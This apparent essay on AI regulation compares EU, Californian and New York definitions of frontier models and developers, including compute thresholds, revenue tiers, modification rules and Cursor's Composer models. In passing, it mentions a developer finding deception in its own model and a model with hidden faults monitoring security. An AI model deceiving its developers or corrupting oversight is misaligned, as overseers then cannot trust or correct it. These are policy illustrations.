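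Even a developer that wants to report its total compute honestly has to decide what to include, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything afterwards. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose the developer of the 27-trillion-token model spends another 5% of its pre-training compute on reinforcement learning. Its total rises from 9.7 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model in California, where reinforcement learning counts. If the developer counted only pre-training, as is usual, it would wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

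Toner and Fist expect companies to exploit such doubts if the duties become burdensome. They liken this to the way many people have split large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

The DeepSeek case suggests that these objections matter in practice. DeepSeek's models came close to the best American ones in early 2025, yet Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none of them. The list does include a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which few people would rank ahead of DeepSeek.

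### Why lawmakers use it anyway

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this. They answer that a law has to identify the relevant models before anyone knows what those models can do, and that training compute is the best available way to do that. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can later check the total against records of the chips used. A capability test is more direct, but nobody can run one until the model exists. The number of users, another common suggestion, is known only after release.

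Compute thresholds also spare small organisations, because training above them is so expensive that a university group or a start-up can usually tell at once that it is not covered. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, argues that the alternatives would be harder on start-ups. If the law were based only on dangerous capabilities, somebody would have to test every new model, including thousands that obviously have none. Transformer instead proposes that regulators use compute to choose which models to test, and restrict a model only if the tests find something dangerous.

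This is a persuasive defence of compute as a first filter, but it supports the EU's law better than California's. Crossing the EU's threshold starts an inquiry that can remove the model from the class, and the Commission can also consider models below the threshold. California's law has no second stage, so if an efficient developer trains a dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, it has none of a frontier developer's duties. The law encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, but this does not apply to developers without a frontier model.

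In May 2024, the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, that also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have covered models that reached that performance with less compute, and its fixed reference year would have kept the standard from rising as the field advanced. The final version of the bill dropped the clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only make the class smaller. The clause would have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it, and they could easily have been wrong. But developers already make such predictions for their own purposes, and the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results as evidence.

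### A laboratory four months behind

A laboratory whose best model can do what the leaders' models could do four months ago is not a frontier developer on a strict comparison. It may never become one, because the leaders will have built better models by the time it catches up to their current ones.

Whether a laboratory four months behind the leaders exceeds a compute threshold depends on how it trained its model. Suppose the leaders train with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the laboratory uses the same methods and is four months behind in scale, Epoch AI's growth rate implies that it trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold and 30 times the EU's. But a more efficient laboratory might have reached the same level of capability with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

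| Test | Trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed", read strictly | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| A "thicker" frontier that includes close followers | Frontier | Frontier |
| EU presumption (above 10^25) | Presumed to be in the class | Not presumed to be in the class |
| California (above 10^26) | Frontier | Not frontier |

In the EU, the first laboratory would probably lose if it argued that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, so a model slightly behind the leaders could still qualify. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

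The AI Act places the second laboratory's model in the strictest class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But only the compute rules require a provider to notify the Commission. The laboratory would have to work out for itself that it had the duties of that class, or wait for the Commission to designate the model, which the Commission can do on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

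The two models can do the same things, so the public has the same reason to want a safety case for each. If the leaders had to argue four months ago that models this capable were safe enough to release, it would be odd to excuse the laboratory now because better models exist. The interval may have reduced some risks, for example by giving software companies time to fix flaws that the leaders' models had found, and the laboratory could include that in its safety case. A sensible relative definition would therefore cover systems that would have been at the frontier at some point in a recent period, perhaps the past year, even if their developers used computing efficiently.

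### Who can move the line

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It has been under pressure to do so for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By Epoch AI's estimates, two models from the French company Mistral AI used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 would have put both below it.

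The Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in late August.

California's definitions are harder to change. An earlier draft of the current law let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power in response to opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can act on the advice. A bill it passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is that 80 models will be above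 the threshold by then.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can act faster than a legislature and usually has more technical expertise, while a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. A legislature can also describe the class in general terms and leave an agency to set the numerical threshold. SB 1047 would have given a Californian agency that task from 2027. Companies have a fair interest in stability because they plan large training runs months ahead, but an agency could protect that interest by announcing each change well in advance and applying it only to runs that had not yet begun.

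Lawmakers could also set a relative threshold that rises as training runs grow. Epoch AI already uses a relative definition in its research, where a frontier model is one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A law might instead cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models of that size will appear in 2030, compared with a total of 235 above 10^26. Developers do not know the size of one another's runs, so a regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold each year. As the threshold rose, it would exclude models that were no less dangerous than before, so the law would still need a capability test for models below it.

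## Whether the size of the organisation should count

A compute threshold treats a small start-up and one of the world's richest companies alike if they train the same model. Some critics want the law to cover companies that spend or earn a great deal instead, however much compute any one of their models took. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI developer has no test of size, so a small organisation that trained a frontier system would qualify.

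### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail for an organisation-based test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, starting from the claim that much of the danger comes from a developer's activities as a whole. A rule about how a developer tests its models would not stop a hostile government from stealing a valuable but badly guarded training method and using it to build powerful models of its own. Nor would it stop an employee hired without proper checks from sabotaging the developer's internal safety systems.

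Even when the danger does involve models, it may lie in how a developer combines them. In one of their examples, a developer has a capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they could do serious harm. A developer could also set hundreds of small models to work on one task, none of them above a compute threshold. And if a developer uses a model with hidden faults to train the next model or to monitor its own security, those faults could affect everything the developer does afterwards.

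Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise many financial firms as institutions, with different rules for different sizes, because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve individual products, because what a manufacturer does later rarely makes a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. An AI system that a company runs on its own servers is more like a bank's product, because the company keeps changing it and has to keep fending off attacks. Open-weight models are more like pills, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

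Their next premise is that a model's properties are poor signs of danger and soon go out of date. Most of their evidence concerns training compute, which doesn't account for the gains from letting a model reason for longer. They also raise a puzzle that could soon become practical. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, should the new model count because of where its design came from? Lawmakers could write a rule for this, but they would need many such rules, and each state might write them differently.

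Lawmakers could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing their models, because a company that found deception in its model and published the results would take on duties that it could have avoided by running no tests. This is a good reason not to make coverage depend only on a developer's own findings, since the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about their models. The objection has less force if a regulator runs the tests, or if developers must run them anyway because their models are above a compute threshold.

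They conclude from these premises that the law should apply to large developers. Their sample wording defines the relevant research as, roughly, any work meant to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of enabling them to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. A "covered frontier developer" is a person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer this only as an illustration. Lawmakers could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

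This wording covers a company that spends $2 billion trying to build a frontier system and fails, even though that company would not be a frontier AI developer under the 2024 definition. This is useful for decisions made before or during training, because the company's duties begin when it plans the spending.

An organisation-based test would also spare regulators from deciding when a fine-tuned or re-equipped model becomes a "new" one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities they have found in any of their models, and report major decisions in between. This would work well for general disclosures but less well for safety cases, because a reader has to know exactly which system a safety case covers. A spending test can identify which developers must write safety cases, but somebody still has to decide which systems need one.

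A developer might try to escape the test by splitting its research among several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with this elsewhere. Banking regulators, for example, look at whether companies are under common control, and labour law has a test for whether separate firms are really one enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier firms in the United States, so evasion would probably be obvious.

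They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. A second organisation-based regime might cover those developers if there were few enough of them. Otherwise, society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The $1 billion test is therefore adequate on its own only while dangerous systems remain very expensive to build.

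### The case for staying with compute

Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had taken the opposite view three months earlier in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft by the experts whom California's governor had asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047. They think the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves and not from the companies that make them, which vary considerably. They therefore prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones, at least for now, provided that lawmakers combine compute with other measures, preferably by using it as a first filter and then testing what the model can do.

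Arnold and Bernardo would use size only to reduce the duties of a developer whose model already brings it under the law, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would use size to decide which developers the law covers. Under Arnold and Bernardo's approach, lawmakers could exempt small businesses, give them lighter duties, or let a company apply for release from its duties, for instance because its model has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk.

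One recommendation is to judge any threshold by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is to the companies concerned, and how well it copes with change. Neither compute nor organisation size does better than the other on all four.

On *risk-tracking*, Arnold and Bernardo argue that training compute still correlates with advanced capabilities. Extra reasoning time improves results, but when two models have the same reasoning time, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Research spending is a weaker guide to any one system but a better guide to dangers that arise outside models, such as the theft of training methods, because a company that spends more generally has more worth stealing. Spending also rises with waste, so a wasteful laboratory crosses a spending threshold sooner than an efficient one. Revenue is the weakest guide, because a company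 with $600 million in sales and a company with none can have identical models.

Training compute is also fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts it will usually get a weaker model. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one and gains much of its ability with less compute. A developer can more easily change its reported spending through accounting choices. Suppose a laboratory buys $3 billion worth of chips and writes off the cost over five years. It could say that it spent $3 billion this year or $600 million. If half of the chips serve customers and the rest are used for research, the relevant figure could be $1.5 billion or $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording does not specify which figure counts, although a full statute could.

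Revenue is one of the clearest criteria. Companies already record it for tax and for their investors, and they know each year's figure early in the next. Compute is less straightforward, but Arnold and Bernardo point out that models often differ so much in compute that a developer can tell which side of the threshold it is on without settling every question of measurement. A company knows its own research budget, but outsiders may never see it.

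*Flexibility* is a problem for any fixed threshold. Arnold and Bernardo concede that a compute threshold adapts less naturally than a test based on risk or capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. That is plausible for a few years, but spending on AI is growing quickly, so more companies will pass $1 billion. Arnold and Bernardo think updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI law. They suggest stating the law's purpose in its text to reassure people who fear that a regulator would expand it too far. The law might let a regulator add only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that substantially increase a named risk.

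It makes sense to use compute to decide who is covered, because it is the better measure for identifying potentially dangerous systems. Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford, so it makes sense to base the amount of paperwork on that. California adopted roughly this approach after trying two others.

### How California arrived at two tiers

The early July 2025 draft of SB 53 applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Despite the name, the definition had no financial condition. The draft's supporters seem to have thought it did not need one, because it included a finding that only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars met the threshold.

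Under that draft, a developer with one model above the threshold could also have duties covering its other foundation models, although it could leave some out if it explained why they posed no material risk of catastrophe. A single model thus determined whether a company was covered, but the duties could apply to much of what the company did. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of mixture a possible intermediate step towards a fully organisation-based law.

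At a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a second condition, annual gross revenue of more than $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. It cited the governor's working group, which had concluded that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter. The figure came from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, which had offered two example thresholds: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The committee adopted only the revenue threshold, so a start-up with no sales and a research budget of $1 billion would have met Anthropic's second example but not been covered by California's bill at all.

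By 5 September, legislators had changed the bill again. They raised the revenue line to $500 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes made to address opposition concerns. But they also stopped using revenue to decide whether a developer was covered. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and that the governor signed it on 29 September.

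The final law raised the revenue figure but also extended basic duties to developers below it. Under the July amendment, a developer with a model above the threshold and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties, while one with $200 million would have had all of them. Under the final law, both have the basic duties.

The two tiers still differ widely in their duties and penalties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, while a smaller one only has to report such things as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report a serious incident breaks the law but does not face them.

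As legislators gave more weight to a company's size, they also narrowed the duties to frontier models, leaving out a developer's other foundation models. If a large developer ran hundreds of small models together, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, its required safety framework would not have to cover them unless at least one was above the threshold. The whistleblower rules are still broader, protecting safety staff who report catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models.

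The $500 million figure is not adjusted for inflation, although the dollar amounts in SB 1047 would have been. When California's Department of Technology advises on the definitions each year, it must consider how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. These considerations favour revenue. None of them concerns how well a test tracks risk, but the department must also aim for definitions that pick out developers "at the frontier" and, for the upper tier, "well-resourced" ones. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

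### New York, Illinois and Congress

As first passed in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. This measure of size is more closely tied to risk than revenue is, because it counts only money spent on training and can cover developers that have no customers.

The drawback is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million hours of chip time. The run would cost about $139 million if chips rent for $2 an hour, which is above New York's original line, but only about $69 million at $1 an hour, which is below it. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore have different duties because one found a cheaper supplier or waited a year.

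New York amended the act in March 2026 to adopt California's approach, including the $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California. By copying one another, these states have largely avoided the differing definitions of the regulated class that Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried about.

Congress could still choose a different test of size, although the draft federal bill uses the same compute threshold as the states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Department of Technology must align its advice with any federal definition as far as the purposes of California's law allow. If Congress did choose a different test, California would probably come under pressure to adopt it.

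### Three developers

The tests disagree most about developers that look large by one measure and small by another. Here are three imaginary ones:

- A start-up has no revenue and spends $400 million of its investors' money on research each year. It has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- A rich laboratory has $5 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on research, but its strongest model took only 9 × 10^25 operations.
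- A subsidiary has $10 million in revenue, spends $300 million a year on research and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It belongs to a retail group with $20 billion in revenue and no other AI research.

| Test | Start-up | Rich laboratory | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (above 10^26) | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (over $1 billion a year on research) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
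| New York's first version (over $100 million on compute, at $2 per chip-hour) | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Lower tier | Not covered | Upper tier |

The start-up is not an ordinary small business, since it spent about $167 million on chips for its training run, at $2 per chip-hour. Hiring ten specialists at $500,000 each to write a safety case would add $5 million, or 3%. Some start-ups would still struggle to find the money and the people, which is a reason to give them help or more time. But they should have to show that their systems are safe enough, because a start-up's model poses the same risks to its users and everyone else as a rich company's would.

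California's use of the preceding year's revenue also creates a delay. If the start-up launched its model in February 2027 and earned $600 million by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. By then the model could have had millions of users for almost a year. Letting companies qualify by research spending instead of revenue, as in Anthropic's examples, would bring some start-ups into the upper tier sooner, although this one spends too little to meet the $1 billion threshold.

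SB 53 does not cover the rich laboratory, because revenue matters only once a developer has a model above the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo's combination would also exclude it if regulators tested only models above 10^26, but regulators could fix this by lowering the first filter. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would already cover this laboratory's strongest model.

Laboratories that spend heavily on research but stay below the compute threshold may be rare. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful new models to pass whatever compute threshold lawmakers set today, and a company that spends $2 billion a year on research can easily afford a run above 10^26. If it stays below, it may have found more efficient methods, decided to rely on many small models, or set out to avoid the law. A regulator would want to know about any of these, so a spending test would be a valuable addition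 to a compute threshold. But the law would have to cover developers that meet either test. If it required both, it would no longer cover the start-up and the subsidiary, and it still would not cover the laboratory.

The subsidiary is in California's upper tier only because of the affiliate rule, which adds up the revenue of all companies under the same control. Revenue from groceries counts as much as revenue from AI subscriptions. Sister companies count too, so if an investment fund controlled both a small AI developer and an airline, the airline's ticket sales could make the developer "large". The rule prevents a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales, and it reflects the owner's ability to pay for safety work.

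However, the duties fall on the subsidiary, not its owner, which does not become a frontier developer merely by controlling one. If the retail group refuses to pay for a proper risk assessment, the affiliate rule does not entitle the subsidiary to the money.

The law also leaves "control" undefined. A parent that owns all the shares clearly has control, but it is unclear whether a cloud company does if it owns 30% of a developer and can veto its major decisions. Large technology companies hold minority stakes in AI developers, and for a developer with $100 million in revenue of its own, the answer could determine which tier it is in.

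If the retail group bought the subsidiary in March 2027, the group's 2026 revenue would probably count immediately, because the companies would now be affiliates and had that revenue in the preceding year. The subsidiary's lawyers could argue that the companies did not have it "together", since they were not affiliates in 2026. Accepting that argument would postpone the heavier duties until 2028, even though the new owner could afford them from the start.

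Ball and Ramakrishnan say that closely related companies should sometimes count as one, but their sample wording has no affiliate rule. Adding one would not cover this subsidiary, because the whole group spends only $300 million a year on AI research, but it would cover a group that split $1.2 billion of research spending among four subsidiaries, which is the kind of evasion they have in mind.

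## When building on another's model makes a developer

The start-up, the rich laboratory and the subsidiary each trained a model from scratch, but most companies that sell AI products start from a model someone else trained. Some leave it unchanged, while others give it more training than it originally had. The 2024 definition excludes firms that build products on frontier systems, but it doesn't specify how much training a firm can add before it becomes a developer itself.

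### From calling a model to copying it

The simplest product sends a user's question to a model through an API and displays the answer. Its builder has not trained a model and has designed very little.

A more ambitious builder writes instructions, connects tools and adds filters, which can greatly change what the product can do. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the American coding-tool company Cursor, gives two scores for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software faults to fix. The model scored 65.1% in Cursor's test, which used Cursor's own surrounding software, and 73.0% in the result reported by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Much of the gap probably comes from the software around the model. Such a builder has designed a system but has not trained a model, so it remains a downstream developer however good its product is.

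Light fine-tuning involves training. Suppose a travel company fine-tunes a model on a million customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. If it starts from the model in the earlier example, which has 600 billion active parameters and took about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the fine-tuning takes 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% as much. The company has changed the weights, but the model could already do almost everything it can do now. Nobody would naturally say that the company had designed and trained a complete system.

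Heavy reinforcement learning makes that claim much more plausible. By choosing the tasks and how to score the model's attempts, the builder decides much of how the finished system behaves. The builder still did not choose the base model's architecture or original training data, so it doesn't qualify on a strict reading of "complete". The company that trained the base model doesn't qualify on that reading either.

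In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of another model (the teacher) and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. If the student's builder chooses the architecture, runs all the training and keeps all the records, the builder has designed and trained a complete model in the ordinary sense, even if most of the model's ability came from somebody else's work. A distiller can therefore meet the 2024 definition with far less computing than a company that does heavy reinforcement learning on a borrowed base.

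A firm that starts from another company's weights should count as a developer once its own training passes some point between the travel company's fine-tuning and heavy reinforcement learning. The EU sets a numerical threshold for this, but lawyers can read California's wording in two ways.

### The European one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as an indication of such a change, and treats the modifier as a provider if its own training used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

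The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount because the same training data costs more compute on a larger model. The rule of thumb for training compute makes the effect clear. Let P be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the original training and D′ the number in the modification. Then

modification ÷ original ≈ (6 × P × D′) ÷ (6 × P × D) = D′ ÷ D

Model size cancels out of the comparison, so for ordinary training, a modifier passes the threshold when it uses more than one third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, that means more than 10 trillion, or ten thousand times as many as the travel company used.

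The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes to generating attempts. If the original model has no systemic risk, the guidelines count only the compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, they also count compute used for things like generating private synthetic data. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a modifier uses 2 × 10^24 to update the weights and 6 × 10^24 to generate attempts. The modifier's compute is 22% of the original if the attempts don't count and 89% if they do. The guidelines don't mention such attempts by name, so the modifier could argue for the lower figure.

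Many modifiers won't know how much compute it took to train the original model. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its own thresholds. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25. For any other general-purpose model, the figure is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the 10^23 at which the Commission normally starts treating a model as general-purpose.

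The fallback figures can be far stricter than the ordinary rule. Someone modifying a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train would normally become a provider at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold drops about 90-fold, to 3.3 × 10^22. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to prefer suppliers that publish their compute figures, since a supplier's secrecy can leave them with a provider's duties.

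The guidelines don't explain which model is the "original model" when several firms modify a model in turn. For example, a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might pass through three firms, each of which adds 30% to the total so far. The final model has had 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, more than half of it from the modifiers. If each firm compares the compute it added with the compute used to train the model it received, none of them is a provider. If each compares it with the compute used to train the first model, the last two are providers, because they added 39% and 51% of that amount.

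The Commission makes heavy modifiers responsible mainly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the systemic risk. This reason is persuasive. The original developer's safety case would probably also stop being reliable at roughly that level of modification, because the developer tested a model that behaved differently. In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet the criterion and called it "primarily forward-looking". Within a year, Cursor had released two models that appear to meet it easily.

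### California's "preceding foundation model"

California has no separate rule for developers who modify someone else's model. It relies on the clause about adding up computing operations, which covers changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

The clause does not specify who must have trained the preceding model. On a broad reading, it could be anyone, so a developer that modifies another's model has to add the base model's compute to its own. On a narrow reading, the clause applies to a developer that keeps improving its own models, and prevents it from restarting the compute count with each round of training.

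Published summaries of the law tend to add the compute used for later changes to the compute used for initial training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the measure as cumulative compute from the initial training and later modifications, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes a metric that covers pre-training and what follows. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, refers to the computing power used to "train, fine-tune, or modify" the model. These descriptions fit both a model that passes from one company to another and a single company improving its own model, so they don't resolve the dispute.

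The words "a preceding foundation model" support the broad reading, since the drafters could easily have written "its own". The law's purpose does too, because a model is no less dangerous when two companies share its training. The best argument for the narrow reading is that a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power, and a company that downloads a finished model has not used the computing power needed to train it.

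On the broad reading, a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight model above the threshold over a weekend might count as a frontier developer, because the basic duties have no revenue condition. A court could avoid this result by relying on the word "material". The clause lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which suggests that they count only when they are material. But the law does not define "material", so a modifier would have to guess how much fine-tuning counts.

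Two imaginary firms show how differently the European and Californian rules work:

- A legal-software firm takes a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 1.2 × 10^25, which is 40% of the original.
- A medical-software firm takes a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25, which is 22% of the original.

In the EU, the legal firm becomes a provider because it used 40% as much compute as the base model's training, which is more than a third. The Commission also presumes that the firm's model has systemic risk if the base model did, which is likely at 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In California, the two models' combined compute is 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold on any reading of the clause.

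The medical firm's 22% is too little to make it a provider in the EU. In California, if the compute used to train the original model is added to the firm's own, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If only the firm's own training counts, the total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the firm has no duties as a frontier developer.

The medical firm does more training than the legal firm, and its final model has had more than twice as much compute, yet the EU treats only the legal firm as a provider. This makes sense for identifying who is responsible for the model's present behaviour, but less sense for finding the most powerful models, which is the purpose of California's threshold.

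The medical firm's position in the EU also depends on what it knows. If it could neither learn nor estimate the base model's compute, and the base model had systemic risk, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the firm would have used six times that amount. The legal firm faces a smaller uncertainty. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and if the base model actually took 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold would be 1.3 × 10^25, slightly more than the firm added.

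### Airbnb, Cursor and a middle path

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that both ways of reading California's clause have bad results. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If California counts the base model's compute and Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer, even though its business doesn't involve advancing AI. If California doesn't count it, companies such as Cursor, the legal-software firm Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could train open-weight models further and offer systems at or near the frontier with little oversight.

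Curl's example of Airbnb fine-tuning Qwen is hypothetical, and the argument works only if the Qwen model was trained with more than 10^26 operations or very close to it. Alibaba has not disclosed the figure. Epoch AI's list of models that had probably passed even 10^25 by mid-2025 did not include a Qwen model, so fine-tuning Qwen probably would not have made Airbnb a frontier developer when Curl wrote. But open-weight models are getting larger, and any big company that fine-tunes one could soon be in the position that Curl describes.

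Curl proposes adding up all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make the change when it updates the definition. But the department can only advise the legislature, so the change would need a new law or a sympathetic court.

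The proposal deals well with Airbnb, and it would probably cover Cursor, which sells an AI product and has a research team that trains models. It works less well for a company whose AI work is large but makes up a small share of its business. Suppose a supermarket group wants to build a shopping assistant, so it hires 200 researchers and does everything the medical firm did. Its AI development is substantial by any normal standard, but might be 1% of what the group does. Lawmakers would have to decide whether "substantial" means a large amount or a large share.

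The test can also be too strict. It would cover an AI company that fine-tuned a big open-weight model on a billion tokens of customer conversations, even though the company had changed the model no more than the travel company did. The relevant difference between Curl's Airbnb and Cursor examples is how much each company has done to the model, and the nature of the business is only a rough sign of that.

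A more direct test would be to require a minimum contribution. California could add up all the compute to decide whether a *model* is a frontier model, and then treat a modifier as a frontier *developer* only if its own training exceeded, say, 10^25 operations or a third of the compute used to train the original. The travel company would be far below both figures. The medical firm and the supermarket group would qualify under the fixed amount but not under the one-third share. Half of the test would be easy to apply, because a modifier always knows how much compute it used.

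The other half would still require a figure for the base model, and Curl points out that the modifier and the regulator might not have one. Outsiders may not know which model the base was. When Cursor released its first Composer model, the company did not say whether it had started from an open-weight model. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that a Cursor researcher who was asked this directly talked about reinforcement learning instead. California has nothing like the EU's fallback figures for such cases.

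### What Cursor actually did

More is known about the later Composer models. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, again without mentioning a base model, and users soon worked out that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi, congratulated Cursor and said it had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

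Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on data that was mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated copies of its own product, where the model had to read files, run commands and fix software much as it would for a customer. Cursor adjusted all of the model's weights during this second phase, whereas cheaper forms of fine-tuning often adjust only a small added set.

Cursor's training made the model considerably better at programming. On Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' real work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, close to the 63.9% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor designed the benchmark and trained the model for the same kind of work, so a large gain there is expected. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, well above the 65.1% that Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5 but barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot reported. On Terminal-Bench,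 a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%, or from 50.8% by Moonshot's figure.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85% this time.

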